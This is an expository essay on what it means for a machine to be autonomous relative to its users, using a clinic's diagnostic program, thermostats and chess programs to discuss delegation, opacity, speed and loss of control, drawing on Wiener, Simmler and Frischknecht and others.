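# Machines that are relatively autonomous to their users

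## People and machines that do a task together

People do much of their work with machines that they cannot fully steer, explain or predict. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) point out in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* that pilots flying airplanes, physicians using diagnostic programs and Uber drivers receiving messages about their next job all accomplish a task together with an advanced machine. The driver may not know why the software sent her a particular job, and the physician may not know which symptom moved a diagnosis to the top of the list. Both keep using the machine because it is useful. Such a machine is relatively autonomous, meaning that it is independent of a particular person, in a particular respect and to some degree.

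A machine that does things its user neither ordered nor foresaw is better described as autonomous relative to that user than simply as autonomous. Without the qualifier, the word suggests a machine that governs itself, because it leaves out whom the machine is independent of and in what respect.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) starts with the hammer. Our early ancestors knew why it served their purpose, and they followed the rule against using it as a weapon, or broke that rule if their families were in danger. As tools grew into systems of many parts, users lost their overview of how the parts worked, and with it some of their control. They gave up more control on purpose, by delegating basic operations to the machine to gain efficiency. A person who has only delegated a task can take it back, but one who no longer knows how the task works may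 be unable to, even if the machine has a switch for doing so.

### Who takes part

What a machine achieves depends a good deal on the people and rules around it. The standard example is a British coal mine, described in Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. Soon after the Second World War, the mine's owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns among the miners cancelled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute, a newly founded research and consulting group, asked the miners why. The men had previously worked small tunnels in stable teams and were paid by the weight of the coal, which gave them quick feedback and a reason to compete with other teams. The new machines needed many workers at once, and productivity was now measured for all of them together, so the teams no longer had a purpose. The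 researchers concluded that the owner could regain efficiency only by treating the machinery and miners as a single unit, and they coined the term "socio-technical system" for it.

A sociotechnical solution is, in the same spirit, an arrangement of people, machines and rules that together carry out a task. Of these the rules are the easiest to overlook. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt an account from the philosophy of technology on which sociotechnical systems consist of technologies, human agents and institutions. By institutions they mean social rules, not organisations. A rule in this sense may be as formal as a statute or as informal as a habit, and user manuals and insurance policies count too. (For AI they mention a proposal to add artificial agents and technical rules as further building blocks. For the purpose of working out who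 takes part, these are still machines and rules.)

One example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible cases of welfare fraud. Whether the agency treats citizens fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency puts catching fraud ahead of avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

Alter (2024), in *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, gives a more practical account for people who have to analyse a workplace. He defines a work system as one in which people, machines or both perform work, using information, technology and other resources, to produce something for customers or for themselves. A work system is sociotechnical if people perform some of the activities and totally automated if machines perform all of them.

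Alter illustrates this with an invented company that uses two programs from an outside vendor to help hire staff. AlgoComm publicises the job, receives the applications and sets up interviews. AlgoRank draws up a shortlist and later evaluates the candidates, while the hiring manager decides whom to interview and whom to hire. Alter lists the hiring manager, the interviewers and the applicants (who are also customers) as participants, but not the vendor.

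That makes sense for describing how hiring gets done from day to day, since nobody from the vendor is present. But it is too narrow for asking who controls the ranking, or who should be held responsible for a bad one, because the vendor developed the ranking program. Chen and Metcalf likewise argue that a sociotechnical view undermines the notion that developers are responsible for their products only up to deployment. So it is better to count as a participant anyone who has a part in the solution, whether they use, deploy or make it or are affected by it. Then even a totally automated hiring system has participants, because its decisions still affect applicants and, as Alter himself says, people still implement and maintain it.

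### A clinic and its diagnostic program

Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic program. A patient describes her symptoms, the physician enters them with the test results, the program returns a list of possible diagnoses, and the physician decides which to pursue. The physician is the user, because she sets the machine to work on a task and relies on the result. The hospital that runs the clinic is the deployer. It bought the program, put it into service for its physicians, and set the rules for when they must consult it and when they may ignore it. The makers are the vendor's engineers, who designed and built the program. The patient supplies the information the program works on and bears the consequences if the list is wrong, although she never operates the program herself.

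These participants have very different kinds of control over the program. The physician can ignore a suggestion but cannot change how the program ranks diseases. The engineers can change the ranking, though they never meet the patient. Only the hospital can take the program out of service, and the patient can do little more than refuse a treatment or go elsewhere.

Knowledge of the program is just as unevenly spread, which is one reason to study the program and the people around it together. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) includes the requirement that users who do not understand an AI system's output must be able to ask human experts, such as data analysts, developers or specialists in the field. A physician confused by the output is better off with access to such an expert, even though the program is the same. *Behavioural Sociology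 of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the more general claim that outcomes emerge from interactions among algorithms, users, organisations and institutions. Even a careful test of the program alone would therefore not show how well the clinic diagnoses its patients.

### Automation and autonomy

How much of the diagnosing the program does is different from how independently it does its share, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

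Automation means handing a task, or part of one, from a person to a machine. Simmler and Frischknecht reviewed the existing ways of classifying human–machine collaboration and found that research on automation is essentially about who does what. Research on autonomy is about how much freedom the technology has while it completes the task people have given it.

Automation can be graded in five levels, and a clinic's diagnostic program could operate at any of them. At the first level, the program offers several diagnoses and the physician chooses one. At the second, it selects a single diagnosis and orders the medication if she approves. At the third, it orders the medication unless she vetoes the order. At the fourth, it orders the medication and informs her afterwards, and at the fifth, it informs nobody. The physician's share of the work shrinks with each level, but the levels are defined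 without reference to how the program arrives at a diagnosis.

Two versions of the program could do the same share of the work, each offering a list from which the physician chooses. The rule-based version applies its engineers' rules to a limited set of data. The same symptoms always produce the same list, and an engineer with enough patience could retrace every step. The learning version adapts itself to the clinic's past diagnoses and also obtains data from outside networks. The same symptoms entered in March and again in October may produce different lists, even though nobody has changed the program in between.

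The rule-based and learning versions look alike on the physician's screen, and her job is the same with either. After a year with the rule-based version, she can predict fairly well what it will do with the next similar patient. A year with the learning version helps her less, because the program may have changed since she got to know it. The two versions are equally automated, but the learning version is more autonomous relative to her.

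Machines at the top of the automation scale can also differ a great deal in autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht compare self-driving cars that need no human intervention. One car always produces the same predefined output from given information, while another learns, adapts and exchanges data with other machines.

People most often use "autonomous" and "automated" interchangeably when they talk about cars. SAE, the engineering body whose standard defines the levels of driving automation, has tried to stop this. SAE (2021) recounted that researchers in robotics and AI had long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, and that the word's use then spread until it became a synonym for "automated". SAE refused to use it, partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern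 themselves. Its effort has had mixed success. SAE has the word in the title of its own magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2022), which reported that the public had quickly adopted it while engineers found it misleading. The current edition of the standard, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still sorts driving systems by levels of automation.

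In 2021, SAE held that a driving system is cooperative rather than autonomous if it depends on outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data. Simmler and Frischknecht take nearly the opposite view. They consider a machine that gathers data from outside more autonomous, because no operator or programmer fully controls what goes into it. The outside networks used by the learning version of the clinic's diagnostic program therefore make it less autonomous by SAE's reasoning and more autonomous by Simmler and Frischknecht's.

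The program has become both more dependent and more independent, because it now depends more on whoever supplies the data and less on the physician and the engineers. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) similarly describes autonomy as "relative", and rejects the view that a thing is either free of all prior norms and constraints or not autonomous at all.

### Control, opacity and surprise

Control over a machine is the ability to set its goals, steer it while it works and stop it. SAE discouraged casual use of the word "control" as well, because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, to mean the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A physician who cannot steer the program might still diagnose her patients correctly by checking its suggestions against her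 own judgement and a colleague's. She would then be in control of her work in this broader sense, but have almost no control over the program.

A machine is opaque to a person who does not know how it gets from its input to its output. The rule-based program may therefore be opaque to the physician but not to the engineer who wrote the rules.

Even a physician who doesn't know how the program works will have some idea of what it is doing and how it will respond. This idea is her mental model of the program, and it can be wrong. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed everyone on board, as a case in which the pilots had manual control the whole time but failed to understand how the aircraft's automated system would respond.

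A surprise is an event that a person did not expect. It may or may not change her mental model. If the program ranks a rare tropical disease first for a patient with a cough, the physician may revise her idea of how the program weighs symptoms, or she may assume that she made a typing error.

An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. It is built on an AI model, a system that has acquired its abilities through training on data. Alter's term "digital agent" covers much more. AlgoRank, for example, is a digital agent because it carries out delegated work by running an algorithm. Neither version of the clinic's program is an AI agent, because each returns a list and stops. An AI agent in the same clinic might be told to find out what is wrong with a patient. It could then search her records, request a blood test, read the result and request another test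 based on it, all before the physician looked at the case again.

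## What it means to be autonomous relative to a user

A machine M is autonomous relative to a person P, in a respect R, to the degree that P's instructions and interventions do not determine R. For example, when a homeowner sets her thermostat to 20 degrees, it switches the boiler on and off as the room cools and warms. Her instruction determines the temperature but not whether the boiler comes on at 3:10 or 3:30 in the morning. The thermostat is therefore autonomous relative to her, to a modest degree, with respect to when the boiler runs.

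M may be a device or a program, and it doesn't need to have a mind. P is usually the user, but it may be any participant, including an organisation such as the hospital that runs the clinic. It helps to allow for participants other than the user because a machine can be quite independent of its user but hardly independent of its maker.

R is anything that could turn out in more than one way, such as the route a car takes or the order of a list. A good deal of disagreement about autonomous machines comes from not specifying R. In reinforcement learning, for example, a programmer decides what earns a reward, and the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, observe that the programmer sets the task while the program discovers the solution by itself. Such a program has hardly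 any autonomy relative to its programmer when R is the goal, but a great deal when R is the method.

Settling something means deliberately making it turn out one way rather than another. An owner who accidentally knocks the thermostat's dial changes the temperature without settling it. But a person can settle something without controlling all of its causes. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with a footballer who cannot control the wind but can allow for it and score from a free kick that is thoroughly under his control.

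Interventions that P could make count as well as those she does make. Otherwise a machine would become more autonomous whenever its user fell asleep. But a possible intervention counts only if it bears on R and P is in a position to make it in time. The thermostat's owner could get up at three in the morning and turn the dial, which would determine whether the boiler came on at that moment. To determine this all night, she would have to stand there and do the thermostat's job. Unplugging a machine determines whether it runs but not what it does while running, so a hospital's ability to unplug a diagnostic program doesn't address concerns about how the program ranks diseases.

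A machine's degree of autonomy relative to its user depends on how much the user leaves open. A navigation program given only a destination has more latitude over the route than one also told to avoid motorways. There is no unit for this autonomy, and machines can be safely compared only in the same respect. It makes no sense, for example, to say that a chess program has twice the autonomy of a thermostat.

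### Autonomy from whom, and about what

The relational idea comes from research on software agents, programs that act with some independence, often on someone's behalf. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) claims that autonomy is a relational concept. It distinguishes between an agent's autonomy from its environment, whose stimuli might otherwise dictate its behaviour, and its autonomy from other agents. *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2003) describes autonomy between agents as a relation with three parts. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) reports this as a triplet in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. X, Y and B correspond roughly to M, P and R, but R is somewhat wider than B because it can include things that are not really goals, such as the moment at which a boiler starts.

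*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) uses a theory of delegation to explain why Y would leave anything open to X. In this theory, a client delegates a task to a contractor, and the task consists of an action and its intended result. In closed delegation, the client specifies the action completely and the contractor merely executes it. In open delegation, the client specifies only the result, or an action so abstract that the contractor has to work out the steps.

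An AI agent in the clinic could receive a closed order, such as "request a blood count for this patient", or an open one, such as "find out what is wrong with this patient", which requires it to find a plan, apply it and choose between alternatives along the way. An order can also specify the action fully but leave the occasion open. If the physician says "request a blood count if one is called for", the agent has to judge whether the patient needs one.

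On this theory, the contractor has more autonomy the less the client specifies the task, the more decisions she hands over, and the more of the checking she gives up. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this checking "control", by which they mean only finding out whether an action succeeded, not steering it. The physician might check every result herself, ask a colleague to do so, leave it to the agent, or let nobody check. Two physicians who give the agent the same open order can therefore give it quite different amounts of autonomy.

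People delegate openly partly to save effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on ignorance. A client often cannot specify the whole task because doing it well takes local, up-to-date knowledge that she lacks. Some autonomy is therefore part of what makes the machine useful, and would remain even if users were more careful. But the more an agent can solve problems for itself, the more likely it is to do something the client did not expect, even when it works entirely on her behalf. It may do more than she asked, or reach her result by a route she did not have in mind.

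Delegation explains only part of relative autonomy. The physician never delegated the weighting of symptoms to the clinic's diagnostic program, because the vendor's engineers built it in and she never controlled it. The program still seems autonomous relative to her in this respect, so autonomy can't be only what a user grants. The schema accounts for this because it depends on what she settles, regardless of whether she gave the rest away, lost it or never had it.

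Sanchis offers three criteria for sorting definitions of autonomy, and they show what the schema commits one to.

- Autonomy is global if it belongs to the agent as a whole and partial if it concerns one thing about the agent.
- It is social if the definition mentions another agent and nonsocial if it does not.
- It is absolute if an agent either has it or lacks it, and relative if it comes in several levels.

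In this list, Sanchis uses "relative" to mean that autonomy has levels, which is not what the word means in "relative autonomy". His word "social" covers the requirement that autonomy be from somebody. In his vocabulary, then, the schema describes an autonomy that is partial, social and relative.

Sanchis's own model is partial, absolute and nonsocial. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute, such as its mobility, if it can choose nondeterministically among several ways of using that attribute and change its choice while running. A thermostat is not autonomous in this sense because it has no such choice to make. Sanchis built an agent that travelled around a network of Linux computers and collected the names of the users logged in to each. One part of the program chose a way of moving by fixed rules. A random part could then confirm that choice, replace it with a jump to a random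 computer, or cancel the move, which ended the agent's run. The fixed part keeps the agent's behaviour coherent. Sanchis argues that the random part protects the agent from command, and that with the fixed part alone it would be a simple program.

It is hard to see why chance should matter so much to autonomy. The person who launches this agent cannot predict where it will go next, but its programmer set the odds and could have set them differently. The randomness makes the agent independent of its user on a particular hop but leaves it quite dependent on its programmer. A nonsocial definition of autonomy cannot capture that difference.

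Some researchers reject the relational approach. In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno (2001) start from the dictionary definition of autonomy as freedom of will and connect it with choice about goals, which is a requirement for full autonomy. Yet they also report an effectively relational view held by the AI researcher Luc Steels, that most robots are automatic but not autonomous because they are not independent of their designers' control. The same robots might be quite independent of their users.

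### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Even with M, P and R in place, "autonomous" can mean two things. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is a thing's ability to take care of itself, as when people call someone who can live alone autonomous. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country.

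NASA's early Mars rovers had a fair amount of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been very costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error over-trust, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation it cannot handle. A harmless example is a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that moves around the house without direction from anyone and gets stuck under the sofa every afternoon.

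The schema measures self-directedness. The rovers could have chosen more of their own actions, but the engineers' instructions determined what they did, so the rovers had little autonomy relative to the engineers. NASA could have increased that autonomy by changing its policy, without modifying the rovers. A machine's relative autonomy therefore depends on more than its design.

Self-sufficiency affects a machine's autonomy in two ways. There is less reason to direct a machine that can cope by itself, and a lack of self-sufficiency can give somebody power over the machine. In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström summarise Castelfranchi's view that an agent is not autonomous from another agent with respect to a task if it relies on that agent for an ability, knowledge or a resource it lacks for the task. For example, if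 the vacuum cleaner is stuck under the sofa and needs its owner to free it, the owner can stop it from cleaning by leaving it there.

Dependence takes away a machine's autonomy only in the respects that the provider can settle by giving or refusing what the machine needs. The clinic's program cannot examine a patient, so it depends on the physician for symptoms and test results. She can prevent a diagnosis by withholding the results, but she cannot choose which disease the program ranks first by doing so. A strict reading, on which this dependence leaves the program with no autonomy from her at all, is therefore too coarse.

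A machine's autonomy also varies with time and place. Frasheri and colleagues mention an agent that can do a task at one time but not later, because its battery has run down. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that a home thermostat, which works very well in a house, would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A machine's surroundings can add to its autonomy as well as limit it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, point out that an organisation restricts its members but also gives them powers and resources.

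Pianca and Santucci go further, arguing that robots in social settings need interdependence, not independence, to become truly autonomous. Such robots must continually interact with the people around them and learn shared practices from them. This argument counts against defining autonomy as independence from everyone. It is a weaker objection to the schema, because a robot can depend on its owner's family for its manners and still be independent of them in how it clears the table.

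### Four dimensions and five levels

Simmler and Frischknecht, who distinguished automation from autonomy, also built a scale for autonomy alone. They found four dimensions in the literature and wrote a test question for each.

- Non-transparency: can someone who uses or watches the system follow the steps by which it reaches a result?
- Indetermination: does the system return the same result every time it receives the same input?
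- Adaptability: does the system learn from what has happened to it?
- Openness: can the system go beyond the input it started with, for example by working with other systems or finding new sources of data?

A system is more autonomous if the answer is no to either of the first two questions or yes to either of the last two. A Level 1 system has none of these four features, and each further level adds one, in the order of the list. A calculator is at Level 1, because anyone can follow how it adds and it always gives the same sum for the same numbers. A program that weighs several factors in a way its user cannot follow is at Level 2 if the same input still gives the same result. A system with deliberate randomness is at Level 3, one that learns is at Level 4, and one that also draws new data from the internet is at Level 5.

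The learning version of the clinic's program belongs at Level 5, since it adapts to past diagnoses and obtains data from outside networks. If the hospital cut the connection to those networks, the program would drop to Level 4. The rule-based version is harder to place. It is determined, closed and unable to learn, so its level depends on whether someone can trace its steps. It is at Level 1 for the engineer, who can trace them, and at Level 2 for the physician, who cannot. Simmler and Frischknecht describe autonomy as relational, but their table gives each system a single level, and their question about tracing refers to "the user and/or observer" without specifying which.

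The order of the levels is a more serious problem. Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, but the scale includes only five, and some ordinary systems have one of the other eleven. A music player that shuffles songs by a method its owner understands is transparent and indetermined, but on the scale, every indetermined system is non-transparent. A spelling checker that adds user-approved words to its list learns from experience in a way the user can follow exactly. A rule-based program that looks up the day's drug shortages in an outside database and applies a printed rule to them is open but cannot learn.

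Simmler and Frischknecht justify their order by arguing that nobody can fully track a system once it learns, because both its input and the path to its output may change. This is plausible for a large learning program but false of the spelling checker, so learning and opacity often occur together but not always. They also concede that the yes-or-no answers are a simplification, since all four features come in degrees. They wanted a tool for managers and lawyers without technical training, and the five levels may be adequate for a quick first assessment.

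Programs that have stopped learning cause another difficulty. Suppose the vendor trained a version of the diagnostic program on a million old cases and froze it before delivery. In use it learns nothing and returns the same list for the same symptoms, so by the test questions it is at Level 2. A program whose engineers chose every weight by hand could also be at Level 2. But the trained program is clearly more autonomous relative to its engineers, because they let a training procedure set its weights from the old cases.

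Adaptability may even make a machine less autonomous relative to its user. In a practice with one physician, a program that learned only from her corrections would gradually come to rank diseases as she does. She would influence its ranking more than she could influence the ranking of a fixed program from the vendor. Learning would make the program more autonomous relative to the engineers but less autonomous relative to her, so its autonomy cannot be represented on a single scale.

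Bradshaw and colleagues object to defining levels of autonomy, partly because it is often unclear which of two actions should rank higher. They cite a 2012 US Defense Science Board task force, which recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of such levels. Much of that criticism concerned older scales that grade how much of a task a computer takes over. Simmler and Frischknecht call this automation and treat it separately from autonomy, but the objection that actions are hard to rank also applies to their autonomy scale.

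Autonomy is better described by several separate dimensions than by a single scale of levels. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden, describes three: how far a thing's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within it rather than from an outside design, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. A machine can be high on one dimension and have none of another. These dimensions describe the machine alone, so they still leave out P. But the four dimensions of Simmler and Frischknecht can also be treated as separate and unordered, each giving a reason why somebody might be unable to determine what a machine does.

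### One program and three participants

The clinic's learning program shows how much depends on how P and R are filled in. The physician has some influence over the order of the list it produces for a particular patient through what she enters. With the rule-based version, she could discover that mentioning a faint rash moves allergies up the list, and use this when she wants them ranked higher. With the learning version, this may stop working after a few months.

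The hospital takes no part in producing an individual patient's list. It can shift the ranking for patients in general by choosing which past diagnoses the program learns from and whether to connect it to the outside networks. If the program kept missing a disease, for example, the hospital could add the records of a clinic that treats it often. So the program has some autonomy relative to the hospital in how it ranks diseases overall, and rather more in how it ranks them for any one patient.

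The vendor's engineers chose how the program learns and which diseases may appear on the list, but not what it would learn from this clinic's records. They could change the method or send out an update only after discovering that something was wrong. With the rule-based version, they would have decided nearly everything about the ranking.

The program is not highly autonomous relative to its engineers in how the patient is treated. The engineers do not decide on the treatment, but the physician does, and a machine gains no autonomy relative to one person from another person's decision. If the hospital let the program order medication without telling anyone, the program would settle the treatment. It would then be autonomous in that respect relative to the engineers, the physician and, above all, the patient.

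Combining these degrees of autonomy into one overall score isn't useful, because the score would hide that the hospital can switch the program off tomorrow and that nobody there can predict which disease it will rank first for the next patient.

### Independence and its signs

People usually notice a machine's autonomy when they cannot control it, do not understand it or are surprised by it. Relative autonomy may consist in these conditions, or they may only be signs of it. Comparing four machines helps to decide which is true. In each case, the user is the person who sets the machine to work.

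| Machine, and what is open | Can the user settle it? | Does she understand how it comes about? | Does it surprise her? | Is the machine autonomous relative to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel: the winning number | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat: when the boiler starts | Partly | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Broken lift: the floor where it stops | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program: its next move | No | Hardly | Often | Yes |

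The croupier who spins a roulette wheel cannot settle where the ball will land. She understands well enough how the wheel works, and no number surprises her, since she had no reason to expect one more than another. The schema as it stands would make the wheel highly autonomous relative to her. Few people would accept that, and the wheel does not settle the number in any interesting sense either, since it does not respond to the bets, the players or anything else about the situation. Although Sanchis relies on chance, he similarly says that his travelling agent would be chaotic, and so not autonomous, if it had only its random part.

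Casinos use a roulette wheel because they want a number that nobody determines. People deliberately give up control to chance in many other situations. In Wheeler's example, two tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves first. The racquet has no autonomy, though the players may show their own by agreeing to spin it.

So the schema must also require that M itself settles R, by a process that responds to the situation and bears on the task. Relative autonomy then requires both that P lacks control and that the machine makes the selection itself. Without the second condition, a landslide would be autonomous relative to the villagers below. Self-organisation is not enough either. Wheeler notes that it occurs in slime moulds and certain chemical reactions, and he denies that it suffices for the autonomy of an agent.

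The thermostat meets the condition in a small way. It responds to the temperature of the room, and its response does the job the owner wanted done. She leaves the timing to it even though she understands it completely and it never surprises her, which is the clearest evidence that relative autonomy requires neither opacity nor surprise. Sanchis reports that several researchers in the 1990s classed the thermostat as an autonomous agent, while his own definition excludes it. Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with an "admirable degree" of self-sufficiency and self-directedness for its limited task. Specifying R as the timing of the boiler largely settles this disagreement, because the thermostat has a little autonomy over that and none over anything else.

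The broken lift shows all three signs, but it is not autonomous relative to its passenger. She presses the button for the fifth floor, and the lift goes down to the second and stays there. She cannot make it move, does not know what is wrong and did not expect it. However, the lift has no way of choosing floors for itself. A worn relay has stopped it from responding to her, and nothing else relevant to carrying people guides what it does.

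The chess program has the same three signs as the lift. Its user can set how strongly it plays and perhaps how long it takes over each move, but she cannot choose its next move, seldom knows why it made the last one and is often surprised. Unlike the lift, the program picks each move by examining the position, and would have made a different move in a different position. Asking users how they felt would hardly reveal this difference.

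Limited understanding and surprise are therefore useful signs of autonomy, since a person who follows a machine's every step and is never surprised by it can often steer it. But a user who relies on these signs will see autonomy in a machine that has broken down and overlook it in one that works smoothly and unnoticed. The smoothly working machine may be the greater worry if it settles something she would have wanted to settle herself.

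### Is autonomy in the eye of the beholder?

Simmler and Frischknecht write that "we tend to call something 'autonomous' if it appears untraceable", and they speak of people ascribing autonomy to machines. One objection is that autonomy of this kind seems to be a fact about the user's knowledge rather than about the machine. Suppose an engineer explains the rule-based program to the physician so thoroughly that she can trace every step. For her, the program has dropped from Level 2 to Level 1 on the five-level scale, although nobody has changed it. If she later forgets the explanation, the program returns to Level 2.

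Part of the objection rests on a mistake about relations. A shelf comes within a child's reach when she grows, even though nobody has moved it, and this does not make reach a matter of opinion. Relative autonomy can likewise change because the user has changed. But this does not fully answer the objection, because growing taller changes what the child can do, while the lunch may have changed only what the physician knows.

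The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that one can say whether something is an agent only at a stated level of abstraction, which is a definite set of features that an observer takes into account. In their account, an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. A learning program can meet all three conditions if the observer considers only how it interacts with its surroundings. If the observer also considers its code, the program no longer meets the third condition, because it follows fixed rules, including its rule for learning.

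On this view, the physician can call the learning program adaptive and the engineer can deny it without contradiction, because they are describing it at different levels. At each level, the answer is right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about it. A physician who claimed that the rule-based version adapts to her patients would be mistaken at both her own level and the engineer's. This relativity resembles that of motion, where a suitcase on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform.

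This makes autonomy more than a matter of opinion, but it does not yet distinguish a machine's independence from a person's ignorance. Suppose a spectator at a chess match has a second copy of the program that is playing, and the program always plays the same move in the same position. She runs her copy one step ahead, so she knows each move before it appears on the board, but she cannot influence it. Her knowledge alone does not make the program less independent of her. With respect to its moves, it is as autonomous relative to her as it is relative to a spectator who cannot predict any of them.

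The same test applies to the lunch. If the physician learned only why the program put an allergy first, the program is as autonomous relative to her as it was that morning. If she also learned how to phrase her entries so that it ranks diseases the way she thinks right, it has become less autonomous relative to her, because she can now determine the ranking. The five-level scale shows the same drop in both cases, which is a reason not to use traceability as a measure of autonomy.

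Part of the objection survives. If the player has the copy of the chess program instead of the spectator, she can try out her moves on it in advance and choose those that lead the program into a trap. She can then control the program by predicting what it will do. Users nearly always supply some of a machine's input, so they are generally in the player's position, and learning more about a machine will often reduce its autonomy relative to them. Wheeler, again following Dennett, holds that one can control a self-controlling thing by arranging the outside factors to which it responds, without undermining its claim to autonomy. That is true of the chess program considered by itself, since it still picks its moves by examining the position. But it has lost much of its autonomy relative to the player who arranged that position.

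The choice of level can also be abused. Floridi and Sanders tie it to the purpose of the inquiry, but people have different purposes. A vendor who wants to disown a bad diagnosis benefits from describing the program at a level where it learns and acts for itself, while an injured patient benefits from a level where it follows the vendor's code. Both must say which level of abstraction they are using, but this doesn't determine which description ought to count.

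It is also unclear how much effort to allow a person before saying that she cannot settle something. Given a month, an engineer could perhaps work out how to make the learning program rank a certain disease first for a certain patient, but she could not do it in the ten minutes before the patient's appointment. Only the time differs between the two cases, so any verdict on how autonomous the program is relative to her has to include how much time she has.

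## Why users do not fully control the machine

Several things, including lack of time, can keep a user from deciding what a machine does, and they affect different kinds of control differently. A user may control the machine's goal, how it works toward it, or whether it stops, and she can have any one of these kinds of control without the other two.

### Aim, course and stopping

An office worker controls a mail program's aim when she tells it to invite 5,000 customers to an event, but she cannot steer or stop the program if it sends every message within seconds. A warehouse worker may be able to nudge a transport robot around a spill, but the warehouse's software sets the robot's destination and only a supervisor can shut it down. A shopper can stop an escalator by pressing the red button but cannot change its speed or direction.

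People often divide control between the user and the machine on purpose. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* mentions a mobile robot that plans its own path while a remote controller imposes the goal.

Users may not fully control even the machine's aim, because they set it through an instruction that may fail to express what they want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man uses a talisman to wish for £200, and soon learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener thought that machines could grant wishes just as literally. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, for example, it may bankrupt him by making bottles that nobody will buy.

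*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes a similar point about AI agents. They act with less human oversight, so they have more room to misread what their users want.

### Delegation

The simplest reason users lack full control is that they want to hand over some decisions. If the physician tells the clinic's AI agent to find out what is wrong with a patient, she lets it choose the steps. She could instead list which records to open, which tests to order, and what to do after every possible result, but then she would do most of the diagnosis herself and the agent would save her little work.

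This argument applies only when the user wants the machine to choose the steps for her, as is usually the case with AI agents. If she then has to specify every step herself, she gains nothing. A knitting machine, by contrast, saves its user many hours even if she specifies every stitch, because she wants it to knit the jumper, not design it.

Wiener compared the difficulty to a problem he saw in slavery, apart from its cruelty. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient, but he cannot fully have both. Wiener thought that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

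Delegation alone takes away less control than the comparison suggests. A user who lets an agent choose its steps temporarily gives up control over how it pursues its aim, but she keeps whatever control she had over the aim itself and over stopping the agent. She could also take back control of the steps if she saw the agent going wrong. She loses much more control than this only if something else prevents her from stepping in.

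### Speed

Wiener argued mainly that users may be too slow to control their machines. He granted that people may in principle be able to eventually understand everything their machines do. But machines do a limited range of tasks much faster than people, so a user may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when her criticism can no longer change anything. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react.

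To control a machine, on this argument, a user needs both an action that would change its course and the knowledge that it is time to take that action. Wiener's analogy was locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his body. An operator who has a working switch but no idea that anything is wrong is in much the same situation.

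Users can lose control of even a slow machine if damage builds up faster than news of it reaches somebody who can act. Wiener's factory owner has plenty of time to stop production, but he finds out six months too late that he should have.

Wiener also had a real example in mind: IBM's checkers programs, which learned from past games by changing how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of working and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped from its maker's completely effective control. He was right about its moves, which the programmer could no longer foresee or dictate, but its aim was still to win at checkers, and anyone at IBM could have stopped it.

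Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified, and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings.

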